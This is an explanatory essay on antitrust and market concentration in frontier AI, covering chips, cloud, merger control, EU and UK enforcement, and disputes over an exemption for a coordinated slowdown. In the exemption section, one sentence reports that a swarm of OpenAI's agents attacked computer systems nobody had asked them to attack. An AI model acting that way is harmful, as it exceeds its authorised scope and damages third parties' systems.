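Merger control covers what companies acquire from one another, but much of the concentration in frontier AI, in the ordinary sense of a few firms holding a market, came about in other ways. For example, Google may have to notify the CMA before it buys more of Anthropic, but no merger authority would have a deal to review if Google spent the same money on chips for its own Gemini models.

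### How each layer became concentrated

The biggest lead is in chips. Nvidia reported about $194 billion of data-centre revenue for the year to January 2026. AMD, the closest competitor that sells similar chips, reported about $16.6 billion for 2025, including ordinary server processors. These figures somewhat overstate Nvidia's dominance because they exclude the AI chips that Google and Amazon design mainly for their own clouds.

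The CMA found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. Anthropic's $276 billion of cloud commitments go to the same three companies.

Frontier models have more competitors. In March 2026 a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). The labs aren't equally strong, though. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places between them on Artificial Analysis's index in October.

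Concentration is harder to measure in consumer products. ChatGPT received well over half of chatbot website visits in the CMA's February 2024 data, but those figures are old and leave out assistants inside phones and messaging apps. Google and Meta can use such assistants to reach people who never visit a chatbot's website.

| Layer | Leading companies | What deals added | What else built the lead |
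|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Mellanox (networking equipment, 2020), Enfabrica, Groq | Years of chip design, and software that programmers already know |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | OpenAI and Anthropic as very large customers | Data centres that profits from other businesses paid for |
| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | DeepMind (which Google bought in 2014), several start-up teams | Research, investors' money and computing power |
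| Consumer products | OpenAI, Google, Meta | WhatsApp and Instagram, as places to offer an assistant | ChatGPT's early launch, default placement, billions of existing users |

Merger control reaches only the deals in the third column, where it can matter a great deal. Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, two months after the FTC sued. If authorities had also blocked every licence-and-hire deal since 2024, Groq might now be a stronger challenger, and Google would have had to find some of its researchers elsewhere. But Nvidia would still sell most AI chips, and a newcomer would still need billions of dollars before its first sale.

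### Suing a monopolist

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but American law doesn't forbid monopoly itself. Winning customers with better chips is legal, however large the company grows.

Two federal judges have found that Google broke this rule, one in search and the other in advertising technology. Neither broke up the company, as Hendrix notes in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (2026). The search case, whose remedies also cover Gemini, took almost five years to get that far. Both sides have appealed, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Google disputes that it broke the law, and the government wants the break-up the judge refused.

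Investigations closer to frontier AI haven't reached court. Stan reports that the Justice Department has spent years investigating Nvidia, including whether it pressured buyers of its chips, and that the company also faces an antitrust probe in France. The FTC's investigation of Microsoft, which covers its cloud, software licensing and AI businesses, became public in November 2024. The following April, the think tank ITIF (2025) complained that the Trump administration's FTC appeared to be "doubling down" on it. Nobody has reported a lawsuit in the two years since the investigation became public.

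David Lawrence, policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in March that the United States "probably waited too long" with the last generation of internet companies, though he was speaking for himself (MLex, 2026). Bill Baer, a former head of the division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, go further in *Too little, too late*, arguing that enforcement after the fact can't keep pace with technology markets at all.

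### Acting before the case is over

The European Commission has moved faster by issuing an order before finishing its case. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on the service. In March Meta let the others back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

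That took less than eight months from Meta's announcement. Goodwin notes that the order was only the second of its kind under the EU's current antitrust procedure, after one against Broadcom in 2019. The Commission said it acted because competition in a fast-moving market can be lost before a final decision. Meta says it will appeal. The order was also unusually easy to write because Meta only had to return to its old terms, whereas an order to give a newcomer 40,000 chips could not be as simple.

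Rules for designated firms avoid much of the delay, because the authority doesn't have to prove that each practice harms competition. In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Its draft measures in April would require Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has, and to share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbot providers. The Commission had six months, until 27 July, to decide.

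Britain's regime is similar but sets conduct rules company by company. A designation lasts five years, and breaking the rules can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA has designated Google in search and Google and Apple in mobile systems.

| Tool | Example | Started | What had happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolisation suit | Google search, United States | October 2020 | Remedies in September 2025, now on appeal | Almost 5 years |
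| Investigation before a suit | Microsoft, FTC | Public in November 2024 | No reported lawsuit | Over 2 years so far |
| Interim order | Meta's WhatsApp ban, EU | October 2025 | Free access restored by order in June 2026 | Under 8 months |
| Gatekeeper rules | Google's Android and search data, EU | January 2026 | Draft measures in April | 6 months allowed |
| Market investigation | Cloud services, Britain | October 2023 | Voluntary commitments in March 2026 | 2½ years |

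The British cloud case was slow, and its result was also mild. The CMA could have designated Amazon and Microsoft, but instead accepted non-binding promises to cut the fees customers pay to move data out of a cloud and to make it easier to use two clouds together. It then opened a new investigation of Microsoft's business software, to see whether its licences make programs such as Windows Server more expensive to run on rival clouds.

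In its April review of the DMA, the European Commission named AI and cloud computing as its next priorities and promised to decide later in 2026 whether to designate cloud services. It left open whether the law should cover generative AI as a separate category.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) mostly stops the owner of a phone system, a search engine or a messaging app from blocking AI developers from reaching users. OpenAI and Anthropic may be among the main beneficiaries. If so, the rules could weaken Google and Meta while leaving frontier models as concentrated as before. Nvidia isn't a gatekeeper, so the DMA doesn't cover AI chips, the most concentrated layer.

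### Separate, supervise or leave alone

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for going beyond conduct rules. They describe AI as a stack of layers in which companies with power in the bottom layers, chips and cloud, gain power over everything built on them. They borrow remedies from railway and utility law. One is structural separation, which bars a company from operating in two connected layers, for example by running a cloud and competing with the developers who depend on it. Another is a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

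Separation would require Google to split its cloud business from its own models. Amazon would presumably have to sell its 14.6% of Anthropic, which would remove its financial reason to favour Anthropic over other customers. Anthropic would still need Amazon's chips, so separation would leave most of the dependence in place unless it came with the duty of equal treatment. Separation would also cut off the kind of funding that let OpenAI and Anthropic challenge Google.

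Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), describe the market for frontier models as highly competitive now but tending towards natural monopoly, where one company could serve everyone more cheaply than several could. This is because developing a model is very expensive, while serving another customer costs little.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $2 per unit to run, and customers want 10 billion units. A single company could supply them at an average cost of $3 per unit. Five companies splitting the market equally would each have an average cost of $7, because each would have to spend $10 billion on development. If demand grew tenfold and development costs stayed the same, the averages would be $2.10 and $2.50, and the single company's advantage would shrink from $4 to $0.40 per unit.

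The tendency toward concentration therefore depends on whether development costs grow as fast as the market. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but that covers serving customers as well as developing models, so outsiders can't tell whether development costs are keeping pace with the market. If Korinek and Vipra are right, breaking up the leader would waste money, and the market would return to one or two firms anyway. They want authorities to keep the market open to challengers, stop leaders from extending their power into neighbouring markets, and regulate safety, reliability and interoperability directly.

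Baasch thinks none of this is needed yet. He said that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now", and pointed to laboratories overtaking one another on some benchmark every week. ITIF likewise treats technology companies' huge investments as proof of a thriving industry. The best evidence for their view is that Chinese open-weight models closely follow the leading closed ones. But overtaking among five laboratories doesn't show whether a sixth could join them. American open models lag further behind, and Poolside dropped out for lack of money. A natural monopoly would also attract heavy investment while several companies were still competing to be the survivor.

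### Does more competition make AI more dangerous?

All three positions assume that more rivals would be good if the market could support them. Many people who worry about AI safety doubt that assumption. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by skimping on precautions. In their model, extra teams can raise the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's progress.

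By the summer of 2026, staff at the laboratories were making a similar argument in public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, every laboratory would be better off if all slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals.

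On this argument, blocking a merger between two laboratories keeps an extra competitor in a dangerous race. But two competitors are enough for a prisoner's dilemma, so going from five laboratories to three wouldn't end the race. Ending it would require a single company, which would leave worried customers and engineers no rival to move to. Even then, Chinese developers would still be close behind.

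A small group of companies can also be dangerous without racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI riskier but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed a slowdown, was winning the race at the time. In September, Europe's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI reduces risk, and also raised the need to regulate the companies (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Nobody has good data on whether laboratories facing more rivals have more accidents. The safety objection is a much stronger reason to regulate how all developers behave than to let them merge.

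### The request for an antitrust exemption

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan to slow the improvement of AI models (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. His first step was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to that alone. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

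Competition law treats an agreement between rivals to hold back their products with great suspicion, whatever the motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that a defence can't rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent an agreed pause.

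The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Telling each other about a security flaw is unlikely to raise a competition problem. Agreeing on a common method for testing models could be lawful if each company remains free to release what it likes. A joint limit on how fast models improve looks much more like a cartel's limit on output.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in California. They claim that the executives' public replies to Amodei amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company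 slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for rules. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, because courts require more than several executives saying similar things on the same day.

The government's response was hostile. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an exemption together, because the regulations would shield them from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. But earlier in the year, senators had worked on a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

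In October the dispute turned to a larger request. AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" is business slang for keeping competitors out. Critics on the left made much the same charge. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lina Khan dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, calling self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

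The objection that cooperation would entrench the leading AI companies applies much more to a broad exemption from competition law than to a narrow waiver. If these companies could agree on how fast to improve their models, they could protect their positions and spend less on competing, and they would decide for themselves how much safety was enough. A waiver limited to talks about incidents and tests would give them far less opportunity to do this. The objection is also weaker if a slowdown binds only the leaders, since that would help the companies behind them catch up.

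The Justice Department can help the companies cooperate without an exemption, for example by issuing a business review letter, in which it states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance of this kind. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all.

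US guidance on collaboration between competitors is thin. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and did not ask for ideas on new ones until February 2026. Omeed Assefi, then the acting antitrust chief, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Others want Congress to define what is allowed. Lawfare suggests a safe harbour modelled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* proposes a measure targeted at security, partly so that American companies can work together to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models' abilities.

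Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, moved towards legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles that include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If Congress set the limit, companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with one another, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

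### Politics and borders

Competition law's ability to restrain AI companies depends on the people who enforce it. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, left on 12 February 2026, and Proskauer describes her exit as widely reported as forced. Bloomberg's *DOJ Antitrust Chief’s Exit Shakes Up Private Litigants, States* reports concerns about interference by lobbyists during her tenure. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the division in mid-2026 without any announcement.

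Woodward answers his critics in Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*, where he calls it "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. Voters can at least remove a president, but companies with large AI investments have good access to the White House, and a decision about Nvidia could depend on that access. When Reuters asked about the Hugging Face inquiry, the department said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That is an odd response from an antitrust enforcer to a question about a pending merger, though it doesn't prove that politics will decide the case.

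Slater rejected the idea that national security should protect large companies. According to PYMNTS, she argued that AT&T had made the same case in the 1980s and lost, and that its break-up led to a burst of innovation. In a speech summarised by Mintz (2025), she said that national strength comes from open markets and that it would be a mistake to copy centralised economies by tolerating monopolies. AT&T is a good precedent for breaking up a company that governments consider vital, but the process was slow, taking more than nine years from the Justice Department's lawsuit to the break-up.

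European authorities face similar pressure. The CMA blocked no mergers in 2025, while the UK government was pressing it to support growth. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, believes that reluctance to regulate is spreading from Washington to the EU.

Jurisdiction limits what even a determined authority can do. For mergers in worldwide markets, the CMA now generally waits to see whether other authorities' remedies solve the problem in Britain too. This saves effort, but an American decision about Nvidia may then settle the matter for British customers. Nvidia is also contesting the Commission's power to review its purchase of Run:ai, which Italy referred to the Commission. The EU court heard the case in March, and its ruling will affect how far the Commission can rely on national call-in powers to review deals.

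Western authorities can do little about the structure of the Chinese industry. They can control sales in their own territory, but they couldn't order Chinese developers to separate their businesses or slow down. This is a bigger problem for a unilateral slowdown than for merger control, because stopping Nvidia from buying a rival doesn't slow American AI and might even speed it up.

### What could work better

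Public computing power comes closest to dealing with the cost of entry. Governments can buy chips and lend them to researchers and small companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a seventh as many as the cluster that Poolside lost. It is useful for academic research and safety testing but too small to make a university or a start-up a frontier developer. The EU has planned "gigafactories" of around 100,000 chips each, which would come closer to the scale needed. A government would have to choose who gets the machines, and it would probably buy many of them from Nvidia, so adding a competitor in models would also strengthen the leader in chips.

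Interoperability, or making products work together, helps customers switch providers. The DMA measures on Android and the British promises on cloud fees are examples. Interoperability costs little and suits the layers where contracts and habits keep customers with a company. It can't improve a rival's model or make its chips cheaper, so it is more useful in cloud and consumer products than at the frontier.

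Licensing would require developers to get approval before they train or release powerful models. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, calls that "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicts long queues and an advantage for China, according to Fortune (2026). The competition problem is the fixed cost. If an application cost $20 million, Anthropic would earn that back in a few hours, but a small developer might give up. Requiring a licence only above a high threshold of ability or computing power would spare most start-ups, but a newcomer would need one just as it became a serious competitor.

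Direct regulation sets duties for every frontier developer and doesn't need anyone's permission in advance. In June Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. That danger would be smaller if the government paid for the evaluators, so that the cost didn't fall hardest on the smallest company, and if a public body wrote the tests rather than the leading developers.

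Regulation of this kind would not change concentration. It would give outsiders some control over companies that competition law can't shrink, and it would work equally well whether the market had two firms or ten. It also depends on legislators, who move more slowly than the industry. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Tolkien's slow-speaking Treebeard.
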